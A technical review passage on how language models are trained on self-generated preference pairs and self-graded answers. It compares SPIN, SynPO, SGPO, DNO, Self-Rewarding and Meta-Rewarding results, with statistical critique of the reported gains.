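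Public leaderboards once made such comparisons easy. LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, added MT-Bench scores to its leaderboard in June 2023 (*Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, 2023), and by March 2024 the AlpacaEval leaderboard had more than 120 models. It is unclear whether anyone still maintains either ranking. The 2026 papers depend on them less because they report their own evaluations and compare each new method with baselines trained or tested under the same conditions.

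## Making preference pairs from sampled answers

Many methods compared on these benchmarks use nearly the same loss and differ mainly in how they make the preference pairs. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the form of the reward determines the training method: a filter for good answers leads to SFT, a numerical score to reinforcement learning, and a ranking to methods such as DPO. In most methods described here, the rejected answer comes from the model being trained. The chosen answer can be the best of the model's samples, a revised version of its own answer, or an answer from a person or a stronger model.

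### Prompts, samples and temperature

Tsai and colleagues divided UltraFeedback's 63,967 prompts into three parts, one for each round, so that the model never generated answers to a prompt it had already trained on.

A model can also write its own prompts. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, trained one to turn three keywords into a prompt. During training, two of the keywords came from a real prompt and the third from an unrelated one, so the model learned to ignore words that didn't fit. To get new prompts, they gave it three words from a random paragraph of web text. Llama-3-8B reached an LC win rate of 24.3 percent with 20,000 generated prompts and 23.8 percent with 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. This half-point difference is well within sampling error, although Dong and colleagues call the generated prompts more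 effective.

A model's answers to the same prompt differ because it picks each token at random, weighted by the token's probability. The temperature $T$ controls how random the choice is. The software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.7 changes them to 0.64 and 0.36, and a temperature near zero makes the model pick the first almost every time. Answers sampled at a very low temperature are too alike to rank, while a high temperature adds mistakes. Tsai and colleagues, Dong and colleagues, and *SGPO* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2025) all sample at 0.7, and none reports testing other values.

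Sampling more answers widens the gap between the best and the worst, but each extra answer adds less. If answer quality is normally distributed, the expected gap is about 1.1 standard deviations for two answers, 2.3 for five and 3.1 for ten, while the work of generating and labelling them grows in proportion to their number. An unreliable labeller reduces the benefit further, because it often gives its top score to an answer it has overrated.

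Some labellers can only compare two answers, not score one. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), described in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), has the labeller compare every pair of sampled answers, or ten comparisons for five answers. It then estimates how often each answer would beat the current model's other answers and trains on these win rates directly, making answers with win rates above 50 percent more probable and the others less probable.

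### Choosing which answers to pair

Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, as Xu and colleagues did in Iterative DPO, gives one pair per prompt with the largest possible score gap. Tsai and colleagues instead keep every pair that passes a threshold. Their labeller rates answers from 0 to 6, and the chosen answer must score at least 5. The rejected answer must score at least two points lower, or one point lower if the model's own answer beats one from the stronger teacher model.

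For example, suppose the model's five samples score 6, 5, 4, 3 and 3, and the teacher's answer scores 4. The sample rated 6 forms pairs with the samples rated 4, 3 and 3 and with the teacher's answer. The sample rated 5 forms pairs with the two samples rated 3 and with the teacher's answer, which requires a smaller margin. This makes seven pairs, compared with one under the best-and-worst rule. Prompts whose answers vary widely in score therefore count for more in training.

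Requiring a minimum score margin removes pairs whose order may be due to chance in the labeller's scoring, but it can also remove most of the data. When Tsai and colleagues raised the margin from one point to five, the number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815.

Developers also decide whether to reuse pairs from earlier rounds, which is called replay. Dong and colleagues add new pairs to a growing pool, while Tsai and colleagues mix in up to 30 percent of the previous round's pairs and 15 percent of those from the round before that. Replayed pairs are no longer on-policy, but they can still discourage mistakes that the model has stopped making and that no longer appear in its new samples.

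### SPIN: a dataset's answer against the model's own

Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN) needs no labeller. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) have the model answer the prompts in an SFT dataset, and always treat the dataset's answer as chosen and the model's answer as rejected. In one example, the prompt asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's answer is that buses have historically been the most popular choice, with a caveat about having no current data. The model's answer gives exact percentages, which the model may have made up. After one round of SPIN, the model answered without percentages.

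For a dataset answer $y$, a model answer $y'$ and the previous round's model $\pi_t$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$$

Since $\log(1+e^{-z})$ equals $-\log\sigma(z)$, this is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$ and the previous round's model as the reference. Chen and colleagues show that a model which minimised this loss exactly would have the probabilities

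$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ describes how the dataset's answers are distributed. The model gives more probability to answers that are more common in the dataset than in its own output, and it stops changing when the two distributions match. The dataset therefore sets a ceiling on what SPIN can achieve, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The formula also explains why they raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 in the last round. If an answer is twice as probable in the dataset as in the model, its factor is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ at $\lambda = 0.1$ but only 1.15 at $\lambda = 5$, before rescaling. Real training stops well short of the exact minimum, but a larger $\lambda$ still makes the changes smaller.

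Chen and colleagues used the SFT version of Zephyr-7B and 50,000 prompts from UltraChat, the dataset used for its earlier fine-tuning. From the second round on, they added the previous round's pairs, for a total of 100,000. The Open LLM Leaderboard score is an average over six tests, including GSM8K (school maths) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

| | Leaderboard average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
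|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 5.94 |
| Round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 6.46 |
| Round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 6.65 |
| Round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 6.78 |
| Round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | not reported |

Another pass of SFT over UltraChat lowered the leaderboard average to 57.23, so adding rejected answers let the model learn more from data that no longer helped through imitation alone. DPO on about 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4 reached 61.31, which is lower than the score after two rounds of SPIN. OpenAI models generated the UltraChat dialogues, although Chen and colleagues describe the answers as human, so SPIN in practice taught a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer a stronger model's answers to its own.

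SPIN trains the model to avoid its own answer even when that answer is the better one. *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* (2025) reassigns the training target during training to limit this harmful supervision. SPIN also did poorly as a baseline for Lee and colleagues, who used UltraFeedback's preferred answers as the chosen ones. One round changed the LC win rate from 5.8 to 5.5 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 7.3 to 7.5 for Llama-3-8B. They trained for fewer rounds than Chen and colleagues and used a different benchmark, so this result doesn't contradict the original one.

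### SynPO: a separate model revises the answers

Dong and colleagues wanted chosen answers that were better than the model's samples but didn't require a stronger model for every new prompt. Their method, SynPO, trains an "improver" to revise answers. It starts from an SFT model and 18,000 seed prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. One round has six steps:

1. The current model answers the seed prompts.
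2. A copy of the initial model learns to rewrite these answers into GPT-4 Turbo's answers. This copy is the improver. Its training data includes only examples where a reward model rates GPT-4 Turbo's answer clearly higher.
3. The current model answers about 50,000 newly generated prompts, and the improver rewrites the answers.
4. Each rewritten answer becomes the chosen one. The rejected answer comes from the initial model, not the current one.
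5. The reward model removes pairs with a small gap in score, and 10,000 of the remaining pairs join the pool from earlier rounds.
6. The initial model trains on the whole pool with the SimPO loss and becomes the current model for the next round.

Because every round restarts from the initial model, Dong and colleagues count its answers as on-policy. As a baseline, they also sampled five answers to each prompt and paired the best with the worst, using the same loss and reward models. The LC win rates were as follows:

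| Source of the pairs | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Best and worst of five samples, round 1 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Best and worst of five samples, round 4 | 11.6 | 14.2 |
| SynPO, round 1 | 13.3 | 10.6 |
| SynPO, round 4 | 34.0 | 32.1 |
| Ready-made UltraFeedback pairs | 21.5 | 22.0 |

Gains on other benchmarks were less consistent. On Arena-Hard, both models peaked in the third round. GSM8K accuracy rose from 51.9 to 55.7 percent for Llama but fell from 34.7 to 31.1 percent for Mistral. Dong and colleagues suspect the reward model caused the drop, since the one they used for Mistral had only 0.4 billion parameters and probably let more wrong answers through.

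The seed answers may account for much of the improvement. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama SFT model on the 18,000 GPT-4 Turbo answers, its LC win rate rose from 5.4 to 20.1 percent, more than half of SynPO's total gain of 26.7 points. Preference training on the same answers, with the fine-tuned model's own answers as rejected, raised it to 24.6. SynPO added another 7.5 points without further answers from GPT-4 Turbo, a real advantage but far smaller than the total gain.

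### SGPO: the model revises its own answers

Lee and colleagues objected that a separate improver has little information about the model whose answers it revises. In SGPO, one model both writes and improves answers, depending on the prompt. The model first answers about 7,000 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo then revises each answer using a good reference answer, with instructions to change as little as possible and not to exceed the reference in quality. GPT-4 Turbo also answers the prompts directly, to add variety. Lee and colleagues filter out texts to which the initial model assigns unusually high or low probability, then fine-tune the model to produce the rest from the prompt and its own first attempt. They leave the reference answer out of this training so that the model doesn't learn to copy it.

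The model then answers 60,800 UltraFeedback prompts and revises each answer, this time with access to UltraFeedback's preferred answer. The revision becomes the chosen answer and the first attempt becomes the rejected one, but no labeller checks that the revision is better. In one example, the user asks for all future answers to stay under 200 words, and the revised answer begins by repeating that instruction word for word, as if the model were instructing the user.

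After one round of DPO on these pairs, the LC win rate rose from 5.8 to 25.2 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 7.3 to 20.6 percent for Llama-3-8B. Ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback pairs reached 9.2 percent for Qwen and 14.3 percent for Llama. A second round on self-generated pairs raised Llama's LC win rate to 22.4 percent but lowered Qwen's to 23.6 percent, though both models' raw win rates kept rising. The method achieved much less with Qwen2-1.5B, where four versions of it scored between 2.9 and 3.5 percent, too close together to show which design was best at that size.

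Versions with a separate improver did much worse, at 6.6 and 11.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Lee and colleagues conclude that revisions fit the model better when it is also the improver. But the shared model also trains on more than 11,000 texts by GPT-4 Turbo before DPO begins, while in the other versions only the improver does. The results tables don't include the shared model's score between this training and DPO. In the SynPO experiments, training a Llama-3-8B model simply to imitate GPT-4 Turbo brought it to 20.1 percent, almost the same as SGPO's final score for Llama. The prompts and the amount of data differed, but the benefit of sharing could come largely from imitating GPT-4 Turbo.

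### A re-implementation of Direct Nash Optimization

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2024, combines several of these sources. Its name refers to a game in which two models answer the same prompt and a labeller picks the better answer. A model at the Nash equilibrium wins at least half the time against any opponent. This definition still works when preferences are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which the Bradley-Terry formula can't represent. The practical version that Tsai and colleagues re-implemented approximates the theory and loses the theory's guarantees.

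One of the approximations explains the minimum margin. In theory, an answer's reward is its expected win rate against the current model, which is between 0 and 1. Two rewards differ by at most 1, so the target probability that one answer beats the other is at most σ(1) ≈ 0.73, but DPO treats the target as 1. Rescaling the rewards moves the target closer to 1, and keeping only pairs with a wide margin reduces the rescaling needed. Tsai and colleagues point out that a two-point gap on a rating scale doesn't necessarily mean a large difference in win rate.

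In each round, the model writes five answers per prompt, and GPT-4o scores them together with an answer it wrote itself. The pairs then follow the threshold and replay rules described above. All labels in the main experiments therefore come from GPT-4o, which also judges the benchmark and serves as the opponent in these results:

| | Llama 3.1 8B, LC | Llama 3.1 8B, raw | Mistral 7B, LC | Mistral 7B, raw |
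|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 35.5 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| Round 1 | 39.0 | 43.0 | 9.9 | 10.6 |
| Round 2 | 41.6 | 44.7 | 13.6 | 13.5 |
| Round 3 | 45.3 | 48.3 | 18.4 | 18.5 |

With Llama 3.1 70B as the labeller, the smaller Llama reached 40.1 percent, achieving 62 percent of the LC gain. With Mistral Large, Mistral 7B reached 16.3 percent, achieving 82 percent of the gain. An open model can therefore do the rating, but Tsai and colleagues had no record of which model wrote the teacher answers in these runs. A full run with GPT-4o took about 126,000 GPT-4o calls and 35 to 45 hours on four A100 graphics cards.

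The makeup of the pairs changed as the Llama model improved. In the first round, GPT-4o gave its own answers an average score of 4.86 and the model's answers 3.28. By the third round, the model's average was 0.26 points higher than GPT-4o's, and the share of pairs in which the chosen answer was the model's had risen from 49 to 72 percent. GPT-4o may favour its own style, but it always saw its own answer last. The model's answers could also win against GPT-4o's by a smaller margin, which inflates the number of those wins.

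Tsai and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the method, using Llama. These runs used a separate configuration, so the full method scores slightly differently here:

| Version | LC | Raw | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.9 | 41.8 | 5,324 |
| No teacher answers | 37.0 | 40.9 | 2,648 |
| Teacher's answer always chosen, as in SPIN | 35.2 | 42.0 | 3,207 |
| Only pairs in which the teacher's answer scored higher | 38.0 | 38.6 | 4,802 |
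| No replay | 35.0 | 41.6 | 2,489 |

Each change lowered the LC win rate by roughly 6 to 9 points. The run without replay started from a different checkpoint, and its LC win rate was 9.9 points lower than that of a matching run with replay. Varying the number of samples from one to seven changed the LC win rate by at most 2.1 points, even though one sample gave 6,733 pairs and seven gave 68,819. In another set of runs, varying the margin from one to five points changed it by at most 2.4 points.

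The raw win rates hardly support what these figures seem to show, that teacher answers and replay matter while the number of samples and the margin don't. Across all thirteen runs, the raw rates lie between 38.6 and 43.5 percent, a spread that sampling error alone could produce. The length adjustment accounts for most of the difference. It added 2.1 points to the full method, which had the longest answers, and took 6.8 points off the SPIN-style version. Tsai and colleagues have not checked whether the adjustment is reliable for answers this long.

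Every result also comes from a single training run. The margin tests included a run with the same two-point margin as the full method, but with separate scripts and a limit on training steps. It scored 37.7, while the full method scored 43.9. That gap is about as large as the effect of removing the teacher's answers, so changes in implementation could matter as much as the pair rules. The loss from removing replay is the most convincing, because the raw win rate also fell by 3.5 points in the matched comparison.

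### When on-policy pairs help

The SynPO baseline also tests whether on-policy data is always best. Sun and colleagues found in August 2025 that the SFT version of Zephyr-7B initially learned more from ready-made answers than from its own, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct did better with its own. Dong and colleagues started from the same kind of Zephyr model, which their table lists as Mistral-7B. One round of training on its own best and worst answers left it at 6.5 percent, while ready-made pairs took it to 21.5 percent.

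Their Llama result is more informative. The model, an SFT version of Llama-3-8B that had not been through Meta's preference training, also gained little from its own answers in the first round (7.2 percent, compared with 22.0 for ready-made pairs). The two Llama models share a base, so the contrast between them supports Sun and colleagues' explanation that earlier training decides which data works better. It isn't a clean test, because the ready-made set was larger, covered different prompts and had labels from GPT-4. Still, the likely reason for the contrast is that the best of five poor answers is often still poor, so a model that already writes some good answers has more to gain from ranking its own.

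Lee and colleagues base their case for on-policy data on a different comparison. With the same kind of rejected answers from Llama-3-8B, the LC win rate was 15.0 percent when the chosen answers came from UltraFeedback and 20.6 percent when they were the model's own revisions. The revisions were also more probable under the model, as on-policy answers should be. But the model wrote them with UltraFeedback's answer in view, so they are only partly its own. GPT-4 Turbo also preferred them to UltraFeedback's answers in about two-thirds of 500 comparisons, so their higher quality, rather than their origin, might explain the gain.

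### The delta learning hypothesis

In July 2025, Geng, Ivison and colleagues proposed the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than the quality of either one. In their main experiment, they trained 8-billion-parameter models on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answer and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. The result matched Tülu 3, which was trained from the same base model with supervision from much stronger models, including GPT-4o. Under the hypothesis, such pairs can improve a model even when SFT on the same weak answers would make it worse.

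The DPO loss makes this plausible because it raises the probability of one answer and lowers that of the other, so the effects of faults that both answers share tend to cancel out. SFT, by contrast, raises the probability of everything in an example answer, including its faults. If both answers in a DPO pair explain a method clumsily but only one gets the calculation right, the model mostly learns to calculate correctly. The Qwen pairs in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* are based on the same idea, with a wider gap between the two answers.

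The margin tests by Tsai and colleagues are consistent with the hypothesis but don't confirm it. Training on 1,815 pairs with a five-point margin gave an LC win rate of 38.1 percent, compared with 36.6 percent for 148,764 pairs with a one-point margin. The wider margin may have made each pair more useful, or a small number of pairs may have been enough at either margin. The chosen answers scored close to 6 at every margin, so Tsai and colleagues didn't test whether poor chosen answers would have worked as well.

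Lee and colleagues assumed nearly the opposite, that small improvements are easier to learn from than large ones, and told GPT-4 Turbo to keep its revisions modest. But the trained model's revisions were usually better than UltraFeedback's answers, so the pairs that worked best also had the wider quality gap. This result fits the delta learning hypothesis at least as well as their own explanation.

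Even if the hypothesis holds, developers still need to know which answer is better. When a large model and a much smaller one write the two answers, developers can assume that the large model's answer is usually better and skip the labelling. They can't use this rule for two samples from the same model, which may differ in little more than length. The ranking then depends entirely on the labeller, which in the cheapest version of the cycle is the model itself.

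## Asking the model to grade its own answers

The most direct way for a model to label its own answers is self-grading. The model receives a question, one of its answers and a marking scheme, and replies with a score. In January 2024, Yuan and colleagues built a full training cycle around self-grading, and later work on the method started from theirs. They used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, so their results are weak evidence about small models.

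### One round of Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan and colleagues took two sets of seed data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people had written and ranked several answers to the same prompt. They used one set, 3,200 highly ranked answers, to train the model to follow instructions, and the other to train it to grade. Open Assistant has rankings but no scores, so a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on the 3,200 answers wrote a short justification and a score for each ranked answer. Yuan and colleagues kept these gradings only where the order of the scores matched the human ranking. A large share of the answers had scored 4, so they discarded some of those to make the scores more varied. This left 1,630 grading examples for training and 541 for evaluation.

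SFT on both sets produced the first model, M1. The grading examples did not make its ordinary answers worse. In a direct comparison with a model that had trained on the 3,200 answers alone, each won about 31 percent of the time and the rest were ties. The round then went as follows:

1. A fixed chat model wrote new prompts after seeing eight examples.
2. M1 wrote four answers to each prompt, at a temperature of 0.7.
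3. M1 graded every answer three times on a five-point scale, and the software averaged the three scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages formed a pair, as in Iterative DPO.
5. DPO trained M1 on the resulting 3,964 pairs, which produced M2.

M2 repeated the cycle with 6,942 pairs of its own and became M3. No outside model labelled any pairs, but Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2 to decide when to stop training. Every 200 steps, it compared the latest checkpoint's answers with those of the previous one.

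The marking scheme adds up points, one for each of these qualities:

- **Relevance:** the answer contains some information related to the question, even if it is incomplete.
- **Coverage:** it deals with a substantial part of the question.
- **Usefulness:** it answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way.
- **Clarity:** it is direct, comprehensive and well organised, and reads as if an AI assistant wrote it.
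- **Expertise:** it fits the question closely, contains nothing superfluous and reflects expert knowledge.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. An answer that only explains why wine stains wool would earn the point for relevance. One that names a suitable cleaning method but reads like a forum post might earn three points, and a clear set of instructions might earn four or five. None of the points explicitly requires the answer to be correct.

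### Results at 70 billion parameters

The AlpacaEval 2.0 figures are raw win rates, and the last row shows the share of answer pairs that the model ranked the same way people did.

| | SFT on answers only | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | not reported | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| MT-Bench, all questions | 6.85 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| MT-Bench, maths, code and reasoning | 3.93 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
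| MT-Bench, other categories | 8.60 | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K | 50.7 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| Agreement with human rankings | 65.1 | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |

The AlpacaEval win rate doubled over two rounds of preference training, a gain far beyond sampling error. The answers also grew much longer, which probably explains part of the gain. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, the model from the second round (M3) beat the model from the first (M2) 47.7 percent of the time and lost 12.5 percent.

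Performance on mathematics improved much less. The MT-Bench score for maths, code and reasoning rose by 0.34 points from M1 to M3, compared with 0.55 for the other categories, and accuracy on GSM8K fell. On AlpacaEval, the win rate for maths and logic questions did not improve. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and they suspect that the Open Assistant prompts contained too little reasoning. The marking scheme may also have contributed, because clarity and coverage are poor indicators of whether a calculation is right.

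To check GPT-4's verdicts, Yuan and colleagues compared answers to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer. Three of them judged each pair, and the majority decided. As in GPT-4's evaluation, the later models had a larger advantage over the SFT baseline. This agreement gives some support to GPT-4's verdicts, but the check covered only 50 instructions, and the judges had designed the method.

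The model also seemed to become a better grader, although the preference pairs contained no grading examples. Most of the improvement came earlier, when training on grading examples filtered using people's rankings raised agreement from 65.1 to 78.7 percent. The two rounds of self-grading added only 3 points. If each of the 541 evaluation examples counts as one independent comparison, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so those 3 points could be chance.

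Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the rejected answers were necessary. They expanded the SFT data with 11,254 answers that the model had scored as perfect, and did no preference training. The resulting model won 29 percent of comparisons with the SFT baseline and lost 30 percent. The high-scoring answers improved the model only when preference training paired them with worse ones.

### Prompt wording, ties and noise

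The grades depend heavily on how the prompt describes the scale. Before settling on the additive scheme, Yuan and colleagues tried an existing prompt that also had five grades but described each as a separate category. A 3, for example, meant a helpful answer that was not written from an AI assistant's perspective. The same SFT model agreed with human rankings on 65.1 percent of pairs with the additive prompt and on 26.6 percent with the category prompt. Choosing at random would give 50 percent, so the 26.6 percent figure probably reflects many ties that did not count as agreement. But the category prompt's scores also correlated slightly negatively with the human rankings (−0.18, compared with 0.25 for the additive prompt). Yuan and colleagues think the additive prompt works better because it breaks the judgement into smaller questions.

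Even with a good prompt, the grading scale has few values, and models tend to use only one or two of them. When Yuan and colleagues left out the grading examples, the model often ignored the required format, and its valid scores converged on 4. The same number of prompts produced only 541 preference pairs in the first round and 429 in the second. The models trained on these pairs still improved on the SFT baseline, but much less than M2 and M3.

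The problem also appears at 7 billion parameters. In *Just Say What You Want* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), Mistral-7B graded its own answers to about 60,000 prompts and gave a 4 to around 80 percent of the answers. If the scores were independent, four answers to a prompt would all get a 4 in 0.8⁴ = 41 percent of cases, and those prompts would produce no preference pair. Answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so ties should be even more common.

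Averaging several gradings breaks ties, but the resulting differences can be random noise. Suppose four answers are equally good, and each single grading varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The average of three gradings then has a standard deviation of 0.8/√3 = 0.46, and the highest and lowest of the four averages will typically differ by almost a point. The software would treat that gap as a real preference. With eleven gradings per answer, the gap would shrink to about half a point. More gradings reduce this noise, but they cannot correct a bias that affects every grading in the same way, such as favoring long answers.

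### Meta-Rewarding: training the grader too

Wu, Yuan and colleagues argued in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) that a model trained only to write better answers would soon reach the limit of its ability to grade them. They therefore also trained their model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on preference pairs made of judgements. The model played three roles: the actor writes answers, the judge scores them, and the meta-judge compares two of the judge's written judgements of the same answer. This judge labels training data and is separate from the GPT-4 judge used in the benchmarks.

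The model first trained on the grading examples from Yuan and colleagues. In each of four rounds, it then wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer eleven times with the additive marking scheme. The averages gave pairs of answers as before, except that a length rule favoured shorter answers when scores were close. In the first two rounds, the model also made pairs of judgements:

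1. For each prompt, the software picks the answer whose eleven scores vary most, since this is where the judge is least certain.
2. The meta-judge compares every two of the eleven judgements. Its prompt contains the question, the answer, the marking scheme and both judgements, and it has to explain which one applies the scheme more accurately.
3. Each comparison runs twice, with the order of the judgements swapped. That makes up to 110 comparisons for one answer.
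4. If the meta-judge favours one position, a win there counts for less. When judgements in first place win 60 percent of the time, for example, a win in first place has a weight of 0.4 and a win in second place 0.6.
5. The software gives each judgement a rating, using the Bradley-Terry formula to match the weighted results as closely as possible. The judgement with the highest rating becomes the chosen one and the judgement with the lowest becomes the rejected one.

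DPO then trained the model on both kinds of pair. As a baseline, Wu and colleagues ran four rounds of ordinary self-grading with a similar length rule. The LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were these:

| | Self-grading only | With judgement pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| After SFT on grading examples | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Round 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| Round 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| Round 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
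| Round 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 |

Self-grading alone achieved more than three-quarters of the rise from 22.9 to 39.4 percent highlighted in the abstract. The remaining 3.9 points are weaker evidence for training the grader, because the gap was only 0.6 points after the third round and the difference between the final raw win rates is less than twice its standard error if the evaluations are independent. On Arena-Hard, scores rose from 20.6 percent to 29.1 with judgement pairs and 27.3 without, and the confidence intervals for the final scores overlap. The MT-Bench score rose from 8.12 to 8.29 with judgement pairs and fell to 8.03 without them.

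By some measures, the grader hardly improved. On held-out human rankings from Open Assistant, the model agreed with people on 62.8 percent of pairs before any training. Agreement reached 66.6 percent after two rounds with judgement pairs, then fell back to 63.0 by the fourth. The grading examples had raised it by only 0.4 points, compared with 13.6 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Wu and colleagues trained on these examples with about a hundredth of the learning rate used for the larger model, so the model may have learned little from them because of the low rate rather than its smaller size.

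The meta-judge also developed biases. It chose the judgement with the higher score 63 percent of the time in the first round and 98 percent in the second. When two judgements gave the same score, it chose the one shown first 48 percent of the time in the first round and 88 percent in the second. Training on its choices raised the judge's average score from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, leaving little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The judge also began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the prompt allowed only whole points, and these fractions restored some of the lost distinctions. Wu and colleagues stopped training on judgements after the second round, and say the persistent position bias hindered further progress.

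Llama still improved a great deal with this mediocre grader, perhaps partly because the method uses only the highest- and lowest-scored answers. Wu and colleagues tested the original model on 170 pairs of its own answers for which GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict, and its judgments matched GPT-4's on just 56 percent. But when the model had been trained on the grading examples and picked the best and worst of seven of its own answers, GPT-4 ranked those two in the same order in 62 percent of cases, counting ties as half.

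A weak labeller can be enough because of how the DPO loss treats wrong labels. At the start of training, a reversed label produces a gradient of the same size as a correct one, in the opposite direction. If a fraction $p$ of the labels are correct and the errors are random, the average gradient is $2p-1$ times what it would be with perfect labels. This factor is 0.24 when 62 percent of the labels are correct and 0.6 when 80 percent are. A weak labeller therefore needs more pairs, but can still move the model in the right direction. If its errors follow a pattern, however, more pairs only reinforce that pattern.

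A separate reward model isn't necessarily a better labeller than the model itself. When Wu and colleagues replaced self-grading with Starling-RM-34B, a 34-billion-parameter reward model, the length-controlled win rate after one round was 24.6 percent, lower than the 27.9 percent with Meta-Rewarding. They suspect the reward model favoured long answers.

### Grading one reasoning step at a time

Mathematics needs a different approach, because a single wrong step can ruin a solution that otherwise looks good. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first tested how well GPT-4o could judge mathematical reasoning. Its agreement with people was 0.32 when it scored whole solutions and 0.88 when it compared two versions of a single step. The two tasks differed in both the length of the text and the kind of judgement (scoring or comparing), so the test does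 not show which mattered more.

In one method, the model writes six versions of the next step in a solution and compares them with one another. A version's score is the number of comparisons it wins. The best version becomes part of the solution, and the best and worst form a preference pair. If all six have the same score, the model discards the previous step and tries again from there. Training applies the ordinary DPO loss to one step at a time, with the earlier steps added to the prompt.

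Both versions share the same earlier steps, so the model learns only from the point where they differ. When DPO compares whole answers instead, it also lowers the probability of the correct steps in a rejected solution.

Zhang and colleagues used the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math, and compared their method with self-grading of whole solutions. These are average accuracies on six maths tests:

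| | 7B, whole solutions | 7B, steps | 72B, whole solutions | 72B, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.1 | 36.1 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| After SFT on seed data | 51.9 | 51.3 | 57.1 | 55.9 |
| Round 1 | 50.2 | 53.8 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| Round 2 | 51.1 | 54.2 | 58.5 | 59.3 |
| Round 3 | 53.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 | 60.6 |

Grading steps raised the small model's average score by 4.4 points over three rounds, and grading whole solutions raised it by 1.2. But the average weights every test equally, including two competition sets with only 30 and 40 problems. The small model solved two more problems on one and four more on the other, and these six account for almost two-thirds of the 4.4 points. The rise from 69.5 to 73.3 percent on MATH, a much larger test, is better evidence of improvement. GSM8K barely changed, from 88.5 to 88.8 percent.

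The seed data also came from much stronger sources than the small model. OpenAI's o1 divided 28,889 existing solutions into steps. For the grading examples, Zhang and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on PRM800K, a dataset of human verdicts on reasoning steps, and used it to find good and bad steps. They had o1 compare the steps and explain its choice, and kept about 4,700 cases where both models agreed. SFT on the seed data raised the small model's average by 15.2 points, more than three times the gain from self-grading.

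Fine-tuning on this seed data made the small model a capable grader. With three examples in its prompt, the base model chose the better of two steps in 57.2 percent of test cases. After SFT it chose correctly in 92.8 percent, close to the larger model's 95.6. The same procedure produced the test cases and the training data, and it filtered out doubtful cases, so accuracy may well be lower on steps from the model's own solutions. Even so, a model of this size can learn to grade a narrow task if a stronger one provides the examples.

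### Self-grading at 7 to 8 billion parameters

Without that kind of preparation, small models' grades of their own answers are often a poor training signal. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) found that models of about 7 billion parameters got worse in the first self-graded round, and Kim and colleagues measured an LC win rate of only 9.28 percent for self-grading. Xu, Liu and colleagues ran three rounds with two versions of Mistral-7B. One reached LC win rates of 19.9, 20.8 and 19.7 percent, and the instruction-tuned version 26.7, 27.9 and 27.0. The total gain is uncertain because it is unclear from the paper which checkpoints these runs started from, but the scores barely changed after the first round.

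*IPO* isolates the effect of the labeller more cleanly. It trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with one round of DPO on the model's own answers to 4,000 prompts, labelled either by the model itself or by an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The average over five benchmarks was 50.8 before training (the paper prints 53.5, which doesn't match its five scores), 48.0 with self-grading and 53.1 with the reward model. Self-grading scored about 8 points lower than the reward model on each of three benchmarks: an easy science test, MMLU and AlpacaEval. Self-grading also lowered the average of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 7.8 to 5.9, but that model was so weak on most of the tests that the drop means little. Each figure comes from a single training run.

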